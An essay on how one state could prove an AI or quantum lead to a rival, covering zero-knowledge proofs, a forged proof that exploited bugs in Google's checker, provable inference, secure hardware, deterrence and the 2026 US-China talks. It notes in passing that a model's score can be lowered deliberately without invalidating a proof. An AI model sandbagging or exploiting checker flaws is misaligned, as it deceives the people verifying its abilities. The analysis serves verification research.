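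The proof works because the friend decides in secret when to swap. If Anna could choose or predict the swaps, her answers would prove nothing. Anyone who designs a proof about a quantum circuit or an AI model also has to keep the prover from choosing or predicting the tests.

Modern systems can prove that a computer program ran correctly on secret data. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The prover runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the total, 5, with a proof. Anyone can confirm that the program produced 5 without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. To make the proof, the system records the state of a simulated processor after each step and turns the processor's rules into equations that a correct record must satisfy.

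The method becomes useful when the program checks something hard, such as whether a secret file contains a working attack, rather than something obvious, such as whether two numbers can add up to 5.

### Google's hidden circuit

Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google found a way to cut the resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography by a factor of ten. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he planned to publish the method, as he had with similar work, but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". Some people worried that quantum computers might arrive before everyone had moved to safer encryption, in which case the details could help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the resources the attack would need and a zero-knowledge proof, but not the method.

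At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, which reported two quantum circuits for breaking the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits. No existing quantum computer is close to running any of these circuits.

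Google's second reason for wanting a proof was that an unsupported claim that someone can break a cryptocurrency may do damage even if it is false, because the currency's price depends on public confidence. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google consulted the American government, and they urge other research teams to disclose such results in the same way.

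The proof covers only a circuit for adding two points on the curve, a step the full attack repeats 28 times, so it covers less than the headline figures do.

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for one addition | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million gates |
| Calculated for the full attack | 1,191 qubits, 81 million gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million gates |
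| Published limit for the full attack | 1,200 qubits, 90 million gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million gates |

The middle row follows from a formula in the paper. Each repetition needs about 197,000 extra gates to look up values in a table, so the first version takes 28 × (2,700,000 + 197,000), or about 81 million gates. The full attack also needs 16 more qubits than a single addition. This part is an ordinary argument that experts can check because it uses well-known published techniques. Some press accounts, including Bischoff's, mistook the resources needed for one addition for those needed for the whole attack, which understates the number of gates by a factor of about 30.

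### How the circuit picked its own tests

Google's checking program simulates the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs and stops if any answer is wrong. If Google had chosen the inputs, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit gets right. Outsiders couldn't easily choose them either, because a single published proof had to convince everyone.

The program therefore feeds the circuit's description into a hash function and uses the output to generate the test inputs. Changing a single gate changes all 9,024 inputs unpredictably. Google couldn't design the circuit around the inputs because it couldn't know them until it had finished the circuit. The program also publishes the circuit's hash, which ties the proof to one file.

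The circuit can make some errors. If it gives wrong answers for 1% of inputs, the quantum attack fails at most 1% of the time. A circuit that was wrong more often would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰, of passing all 9,024 tests.

This many tests are needed because a prover who works alone can try again. 1,000 tests would miss such a circuit only about once in 23,000 times, but the prover could keep making trivial changes to a bad circuit, getting 1,000 new inputs each time, until it passed by luck. That would take about 23,000 attempts on average. With the larger number of tests it would take about 2¹³⁰, which is more than anyone could make. If a sceptic supplied fresh random inputs and allowed only one attempt, 1,000 tests would be plenty.

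The proof didn't persuade everyone by itself. Two days after Google's announcement, someone started a thread on a post-quantum cryptography forum, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), and asked whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack. The poster usually doubted attacks whose details were secret and which no existing computer could run, but he took this one more seriously because of the reputations of the people behind it and because Google had brought forward its own move to safer encryption. A rival government might well reason the same way and give more weight to the leader's actions than to mathematics that few of its officials can follow.

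### A forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's. It described a circuit with 1,164 qubits and 8.3 million total operations, compared with Google's 17 million. The circuit also had no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google's program accepted the proof, and nobody could have distinguished it from an honest one by looking at the cryptography.

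The company had exploited bugs in the checking program. A circuit file lists its operations by number, and the program didn't check that the numbers were valid, so certain invalid numbers made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as both input and output, which can erase information in a way that real quantum gates cannot. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

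Google fixed the bugs, and its own claim was unaffected. The forged proof was valid in a narrow sense, because the program had run and reported zero gates, but that count was wrong. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge systems still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts.

This is a serious problem between governments, because a leader that writes the checking program could deliberately leave a bug in it. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its simulator with good instructions. A leader should likewise publish its checking program well before the test and invite the rival's programmers to attack it. If the leader claims that its models are very good at finding software flaws, the rival has even more reason to worry, because those models would be ideal for forging the proof.

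The cryptography behind a proof might also fail. Babbush and colleagues note that the last layer of their proof relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it. A rival that believed Anthropic and OpenAI's December announcement of weaknesses would also have reason to distrust any proof from the United States that used older methods. Proofs can instead rely on hash functions alone, which would be safer.

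### How long the secret lasted

André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched Google's circuits on 1 June 2026, 62 days after Google's announcement. His paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), describes a circuit that uses 1,192 qubits, about 1.5% more than Google's, but roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He published the design and the code. Bischoff writes that the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney, who helped design Google's circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher as the first to match them.

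Google's earlier papers had revealed the main idea. The part of adding two points that uses the most resources is a multiplication, and Gidney says his team had described a more efficient way to multiply in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, published four months before the proof. The team knew that anyone who connected the two papers could work out the secret. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, thinks security planners had needed Schrottenloher's open version all along.

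Outsiders soon went further. Google had published its checking program so that people could verify the proof, but it could also measure anyone's circuit. Eigen Labs used it to launch an open competition, ECDSA.Fail, on 30 May, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). More than 100 people took part with the help of AI agents. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better.

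*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in the competition had fallen from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion by 26 July, while Google's best circuit scored 2.993 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the competition supplied one of the two points in an easier form. But a version adapted for the full attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, still fewer of each than either of Google's circuits. AI agents are good at improving anything that a program can score, so a leader that publishes a checking program may be giving its rival a target to optimise.

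Gidney no longer thinks the zero-knowledge proof was a good idea and concludes, "We should just publish openly." Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that the publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Gidney cites the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Finally, criminals and spies can learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten for the answer.

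His conclusion makes sense for Google, which mainly wanted to warn people who rely on old encryption. Publishing the circuits would have warned them just as well. But a government may want its rival to believe in its lead without catching up. However the government proves that lead, a believable announcement will draw attention and reveal that a solution exists. A proof like Google's could still keep the rest of the method secret for a while, and 62 days is a large part of a three-month lead. The secret might have lasted longer if Google hadn't already published the main idea, although Gidney doubts it would have lasted long.

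### The same proof for an AI model

A leader could prove a model's score in four steps:

1. It publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, along with the model's instructions and tools.
2. The rival supplies tests that the leader has never seen.
3. The model takes the tests under a zero-knowledge proof or inside secure hardware, and a program that both sides have approved marks the answers.
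4. The leader publishes the score and nothing else.

The leader has to publish the hash before it sees the tests, or it could train the model on them. The rival might set impossible tests to make the leader look weak. To prevent this, the two sides can agree on a large pool of tasks and draw from it at random. Each side publishes the hash of a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which tasks the model gets. Neither side can steer the draw, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.

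Google's method of generating tests from the hash would work less well for AI. It suits problems that a computer can produce by the thousand, but a good AI test might consist of 20 tasks that each take an expert a day. A leader could keep changing a meaningless digit in its model until the hash selected 20 easy tasks.

The claim also has to state how many attempts the model made and how much text it could write, or the leader could report only the best of a thousand runs. It has to cover the prompts too, since a human expert could hide most of a solution in them. With these conditions, the proof shows that every word of the answers came from the committed model and not from experts in the next room, which a visitor watching a screen could not confirm.

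The drawback is the amount of computation. Google's program checked at most 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or about 150 billion in total. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time does about 200 billion calculations to write one token, and a long task can take millions of tokens. A general-purpose proof system would be far too slow, so developers need one built for language models.

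Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype system for provable inference, in November 2026. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Rinberg and his co-authors explain that a company can use such a system to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. They mainly had customers in mind, who currently can't tell whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. But they also suggest that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, which is close to what a regime would need.

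FlashProve works with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that its overhead is 70 to 95 times. That is far too much for everyday use but affordable for a demonstration between governments. If the price rose in proportion, the long hacking attempts that cost Britain's AI Security Institute about $85 each would cost roughly $6,000 to $8,000 each, and a hundred would cost less than $1 million.

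The leader could avoid most of that cost by proving only a random sample of answers. Suppose the model gives 10,000 short answers. The leader publishes a hash of each, and the rival then picks 100 at random for the leader to prove. If the leader had faked 5% of the answers, the rival would have only a 0.6% chance of missing all the fakes. Proving only the sample would roughly double the total cost instead of raising it more than seventyfold.

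FlashProve shows which model wrote an answer, but not whether the answer is right. To publish only the score, the leader would also have to run the marking program inside the proof. This is fairly easy for a mathematical answer but much harder for an attack on a network of 20 simulated computers, because the proof would have to cover all 20. The rival could run the network instead, but it would then see every step of the attack.

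Some abilities don't need a special proof. A leader that can break an encryption method quickly can show this by recovering secret keys that its rival generated, as in the test of the HAWK attack, but without publishing its code. Like Anna's answers about the balls, the correct keys reveal almost nothing about how the leader found them.

### Proving a lead in months

The leader can also use a hash of a model to prove how long it has had an ability. Suppose it publishes the hash on 1 September. In December, the rival's best model reaches 80% on a difficult kind of task for the first time. The rival then writes new tests of that kind, and the leader proves that its September model also scores 80% on them. This shows that the leader was at least three months ahead at that level.

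The demonstration reveals very little, because the rival has just acquired the same ability. The leader doesn't have to show its current best model, and it couldn't have trained the September model on tests written later. It also has to commit to the instructions and tools on the same date as the model, because later improvements to them would make the old model look better than it was.

However, the evidence is always out of date. It might show, for example, that the leader was three months ahead in September, but the rival may have caught up since. A leader that published a hash every month could build a record of its lead, and a rival would find a steady lead over a year harder to dismiss than a single result. The method is also useless for an ability that the rival never reaches, unless the leader is willing to prove it early.

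### Sealed computers

Secure hardware is the alternative to a mathematical proof. The processor keeps the model and the tests encrypted while it works on them, then signs a statement that identifies the program it ran and gives the result. This usually slows a model down far less than a zero-knowledge proof does, and it can handle large simulated networks. It also hides the rival's tests from the leader, which would see all of them in a zero-knowledge proof because it runs the model itself. Those tests could reveal what the rival is worried about or which of its own systems it thinks are weak.

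| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the model | The leader | The leader |
| Who can see the rival's tests | The leader and the rival | Only the rival |
| Extra computation | 70 to 95 times for FlashProve | Usually small |
| What the rival has to trust | The cryptography and the checking program | The chip, its manufacturer and the program |

For the two leading AI powers, the last row is the main difficulty. American companies design most of the chips that could run the leader's best models, and the Chinese government would suspect them of building in a way to forge the signature. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from supposedly secure chips in their physical possession, and the leader would have unlimited time with its own chips.

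The two sides could reduce this problem by letting the rival pick the machine at random from a large batch and keeping it in a neutral country under joint guard. The rival might also ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model wrote a small sample of the answers. This would probably reveal whether the chip had signed answers that the model didn't write.

### Why a proof gives a minimum and never a maximum

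A valid proof that a model scored 80% on a test shows that it can score at least 80%. The leader can't prove that the model is unable to do better, because nobody can test every other prompt, tool and round of extra training. The leader may also have a stronger model that it didn't enter in the test.

A low score proves even less, because the leader can lower it on purpose, for example by telling the model to get half the answers wrong, and the proof would still be valid. Google's proof had the same limitation. It showed that someone could add two points with 2.7 million gates and 1,175 qubits, but not that this was the best possible design, and outside researchers with AI agents beat that design within four months.

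This suits a leader that wants to look strong, since it only needs to prove a minimum. But the lead also depends on the most that the rival can do, which the leader can't prove. If both sides' models took the same tests in a sealed computer that reported only which one did better, the rival could deliberately lose by entering a weak model, and the leader would overestimate its lead.

If a regime banned models above a certain level of ability, a low score would not prove that either side had complied, because ability can be hidden. Inspectors would have to check something harder to hide, such as computing power.

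## How the rival judges the claim and what it may do next

When a leader demonstrates its AI, the rival's government has to decide how much to believe and how to respond. Belief alone doesn't determine the response, since a government may be sure it is behind and still refuse every offer, as Stalin did in 1946, or doubt the lead and prepare for the worst anyway.

### What the rival's analysts would ask

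To find out whether a weaker side could have faked the result, the rival's analysts can try to fake it themselves. If their engineers match the demonstration in two weeks with a worse model and a lot of human help, the demonstration is weak evidence of a lead. If a well-funded team has made no progress after three months, that failure is better evidence of a lead than any statement from the leader.

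They can also compare the claim with their own country's progress. Suppose that China's best unreleased model has a time horizon of 12 hours and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Its developers would expect to reach 27 hours in a little over four months, so an American claim to have a 27-hour model would imply a lead of about that length and be easy to believe. A claim of 200 hours would imply a lead of more than fourteen months, far more than recent estimates, so the analysts should demand much better evidence. They might still be wrong to reject it, because China's rate of progress is a poor guide if American models have begun to speed up American research.

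It is harder to judge whether the ability bears on power. The Go-playing program AlphaGo had no military use, but it impressed Chinese military researchers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a study which found that these researchers consistently linked the abilities of AlphaGo's developer, Google DeepMind, to American state power. The Chinese government might therefore give an American company's mathematical proof more weight than the company expects.

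But a rival with nuclear weapons may accept that the leader's AI is better and still feel safe. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a rival might accept limits, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A rival that agrees with him has much less reason to fear a lead of any size.

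The analysts would also ask how long the lead will last. A rival that expects to catch up in a year has little reason either to sign a permanent agreement now or to start a war.

### What Chinese sources say about the gap

Chinese sources gave few direct answers to these questions in 2026. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November Ahmed (2026), a Western technology journalist, wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on copying from American models.

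Two officials could disagree about the size of the American lead and both be right. If an American model scores 97% on a test and a Chinese one scores 94%, the gap is 3 percentage points, but the Chinese model fails twice as often. American models might also have passed 94% nine months earlier. An official who wants to play down the gap can cite the 3 points, while one who wants a bigger budget can cite the nine months.

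Chow (2026) reports in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’* that a University of Hong Kong academic thinks China's strengths in energy and industrial applications could erode the American lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more optimistic, at least about hardware. He said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips.

None of this shows what Xi Jinping's advisers tell him. The Chinese government's published accounts of its AI talks with the United States don't mention the gap, and a state newspaper has reasons to encourage its readers whatever the government privately thinks. If the government believed the gap was 3 percent, it would see little need for concessions, but it would also have good reason to say 3 percent in public if it feared the gap was nine months.

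### Disbelief

The rival's easiest response is to disbelieve the claim, because that requires no change of policy. Rendall and his co-authors call AI a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they think existing tests are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. In the worst case, they go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning.

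Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Such disbelief makes both a bargain and a preventive attack less likely. It is also more likely when the leader's evidence is secret or very technical, or when the rival's own developers have been assuring their government that they are nearly level with the leader.

A rival may also pretend not to believe the claim. Admitting that it is behind would weaken its position in negotiations, so its public statements are poor evidence of what it believes. Its actions are harder to fake. If a leader claims that its AI can break a type of encryption and the rival's ministries quietly stop using that encryption, they probably took the claim seriously.

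### Accepting a regime

A rival has most reason to accept limits if it believes the lead is real, expects to lose more from a contest than from a deal, and trusts the leader to keep its side of the deal. A danger to both sides adds to that reason, because a government that fears losing control of its own AI gains something from a safety agreement even if it isn't behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a strategy on this hope in June 2024. He wanted the United States to race ahead, use part of its lead to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and his co-authors see several gaps in this plan. It seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into agreement or disarm it without unacceptable losses.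 It also assumes that an American government with such an advantage would still want a safety regime. A rival is most likely to doubt this last assumption, because by then it could not enforce the American promise.

### Racing harder

Racing makes most sense to a rival that believes the lead is real but thinks it can close the gap. A demonstration can encourage a race by showing that the goal is reachable and frightening the rival's government into paying for the effort. Safety is likely to suffer in such a race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

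Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to reach it first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry. But they warn that China may feel it has to race if the story becomes widely believed.

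Public behaviour is weak evidence here, since a government racing in secret would try to look as if it wasn't. Part of their case is also already out of date. They wrote in October that Washington had not consistently acted as if it were racing either, because it had let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. That could be preparation for a long race or simply distrust of an unreliable supplier.

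### Sabotage and attack

A rival that believes in the lead, can't catch up and fears what the leader will do may try to stop the leader's programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such action could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

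AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out their reasoning. The first country with a monopoly on superintelligence would probably dominate the others, and the major powers know this, so they watch each other's AI programmes closely. If one of them makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes. Each power expects this, so none makes the attempt. To make deterrence more stable, the three authors want governments to communicate, verify each other's claims, prepare methods of sabotage, and build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

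Mutual Assured Destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival finishes developing its AI. A government therefore has to know how close its rival is to finishing, and a guest writer in AI Frontiers doubts that it can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and America's rivals would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories working on advanced models. Spying could also cause trouble, because an agent who can report on a rival's research can usually steal it too.

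A government that misses a breakthrough may lose everything, and one that mistakes a new cloud-computing service for a superintelligence project may start a war. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one in every hundred large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies flag 95% of the dangerous projects but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they would flag about six, and about five of those would be harmless.

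Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that states need ways to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", said that cyber-espionage is relatively easy, and expected AI tools to help with verification once advanced AI no longer requires huge data centres. The guest author answers that those tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have also defended the broader case, writing of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". That is a reason to want deterrence, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to see.

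A leader that proves its lead by showing a dangerous model spares its rival from having to guess from chip shipments whether such a model exists. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks could reliably destroy an AI programme. But they think an attack would be much more likely if the rival could see that the leader's AI was rapidly improving itself. Evidence of rapid self-improvement would therefore be one of the most dangerous proofs of a lead to show, as well as one of the most convincing.

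### Why strength may need to come with restraint

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could assure other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think this is easier than it looks, because a rival may doubt that AI could ever give one country such an overwhelming advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Restraint has to reduce only the rival's fear that the United States would use such an advantage to trample it, and only enough to make attacking a bad choice for the rival.

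A demonstration has the opposite effect, because it raises the first two. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the leader trampled it, and 20 if it fought a preventive war, which would certainly stop the leader's programme. The rival should then attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%.

| What the rival believes | Before the demonstration | After it | After it, with proof of restraint |
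|---|---|---|---|
| An overwhelming advantage is possible | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| If so, the leader will get it | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| If it does, it will trample the rival | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Overall chance of trampling | 15% | 38% | 19% |
| Rival's better choice | Wait | Attack | Wait |

The real threshold is probably higher, because an attack might fail. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the programme, the rival should attack only if it thought the chance of trampling was above 40%, and the demonstration alone would no longer provoke a war. But a leader can't see these numbers, and would take a large risk by assuming that they would keep the rival from attacking.

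### Why restraint is hard to prove

An aggressive leader has as much reason as a peaceful one to look restrained, and often more. Suppose a preventive war would set the leader back 10 units, and that an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating the rival and a restrained one nothing. Either would give up 5 to make a gesture that prevented the war. The restrained leader would then lose 5 instead of 10, while the aggressive one would go on to dominate the rival and finish 95 ahead. The rival therefore can't tell from the gesture which kind of leader it faces. Patell and Guest prove a general version of this in their model and conclude that sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint.

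A penalty that the leader faces only if it breaks its promise works better. In this example, the penalty must be at least 100 so that an aggressive leader gains nothing by trampling the rival. The rival can then feel safe without knowing what the leader wants to do.

Such a large penalty is hard to arrange. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains from it, and a state with an overwhelming advantage may not care what other states think. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a "type shift problem", in which a government's intentions can change. A president may be sincere and then leave office, or may find dominance more attractive once it is within reach.

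### What the United States could offer

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would each be too weak alone. Regular diplomacy would give a rival fresh evidence of American intentions, though verbal assurances alone are easy to give. The government could appoint military leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave.

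Congress could also make a surprise attack harder to order, depending on how it words the law. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so that definition might not cover it.

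Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new oversight for secret weapons derived from AI, other countries might conclude that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, but a leader can't always prove restraint without also revealing something about its strength.

They also describe more drastic options, which they consider very unlikely at present:

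| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. That country can seize or destroy them if the United States breaks its promise. | The chips may be worth less than dominance, and a strong enough country might take them back by force. |
| Active shields | Weapons have built-in limits, so they can fire only after an enemy attacks or only inside a set area. | Either side may trick the sensors, and the United States may keep other weapons without limits. |
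| Automatic degradation | An American first strike triggers a lock on important American systems, such as military data centres. | A false alarm could disable the country, and the government might build new systems without the lock. |

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for the last idea. If any participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

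The strongest assurance would be to make trampling impossible, for instance by building only AI that can't or won't help with it. But nobody knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and even a well-behaved model doing ordinary scientific research might produce technology the military could use. The rival would also need proof that the models it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Cryptographic proofs are little help because they establish only a minimum level of ability.

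### Showing that AI development is benign

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, addresses a broader problem than an overwhelming American advantage. He wants developers and governments to be able to show that their AI is not a significant danger to others. Outsiders should have good reason to believe that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let anyone steal its technology, that its statements about safety and use are complete and true, and that it doesn't plan to do harm. They should also see signs of any change in its plans early enough to respond.

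Brundage expects many developers to cut corners if they can't tell whether others are being careful. Credible evidence would let each side slow down, so it could weaken the urge to race as well as to attack. But AI has so many uses that no inspection can easily rule out the harmful ones, and evidence that reassures outsiders may also reveal trade secrets or weaken security.

Brundage's plan starts with deciding what information outsiders need. Governments would then track computing power well enough to rule out large secret projects, since proof that one project is harmless is of little use if another could be hidden. They would combine inspections and intelligence with rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, for example when a laboratory shows auditors the wrong model. Brundage also wants more research and some prominent trial runs. He takes inspiration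 from the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions.

A trial run of this kind seems more achievable than a binding promise about superintelligence. It could begin with commercial models, and the two governments could share more as trust grew. Brundage acknowledges that a military may choose not to look benign, because a frightening reputation can deter attack. A leader that wants its rival to accept a regime has to convince the rival that it is dangerous enough to make a deal worthwhile and that it can be trusted with one.

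### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many estimates put the American lead at about six months, and AI had become a subject of the regular US-China trade consultations. The two sides held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement in New York in September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

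When Xi then visited Washington, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The leaders did not agree to limit models, chips or training. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

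According to the same article, Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but at one point he said only that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Neither version would limit how capable either side's AI becomes. The narrower one might also let an AI choose the targets once a person had approved the operation.

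The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces a report by the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either government's account, but neither Xinhua nor Bessent, as Reuters quoted him, used the phrase "minimum guardrails". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said on the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness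 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left open.

We can't tell from these talks whether a six-month lead was too small or too large to win China's agreement to limits, because the American president didn't want new limits and made Beijing no offer. Xi asked for coordination, but the published accounts don't specify which limits he would accept or whether he would allow inspections. The two leaders were also bargaining over tariffs, farm products, Taiwan and Iran, any of which could have affected what they were willing to say about AI.

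Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If their officials exchange methods for testing models, the two governments could agree on what counts as a fair test before either has to believe the other's results.
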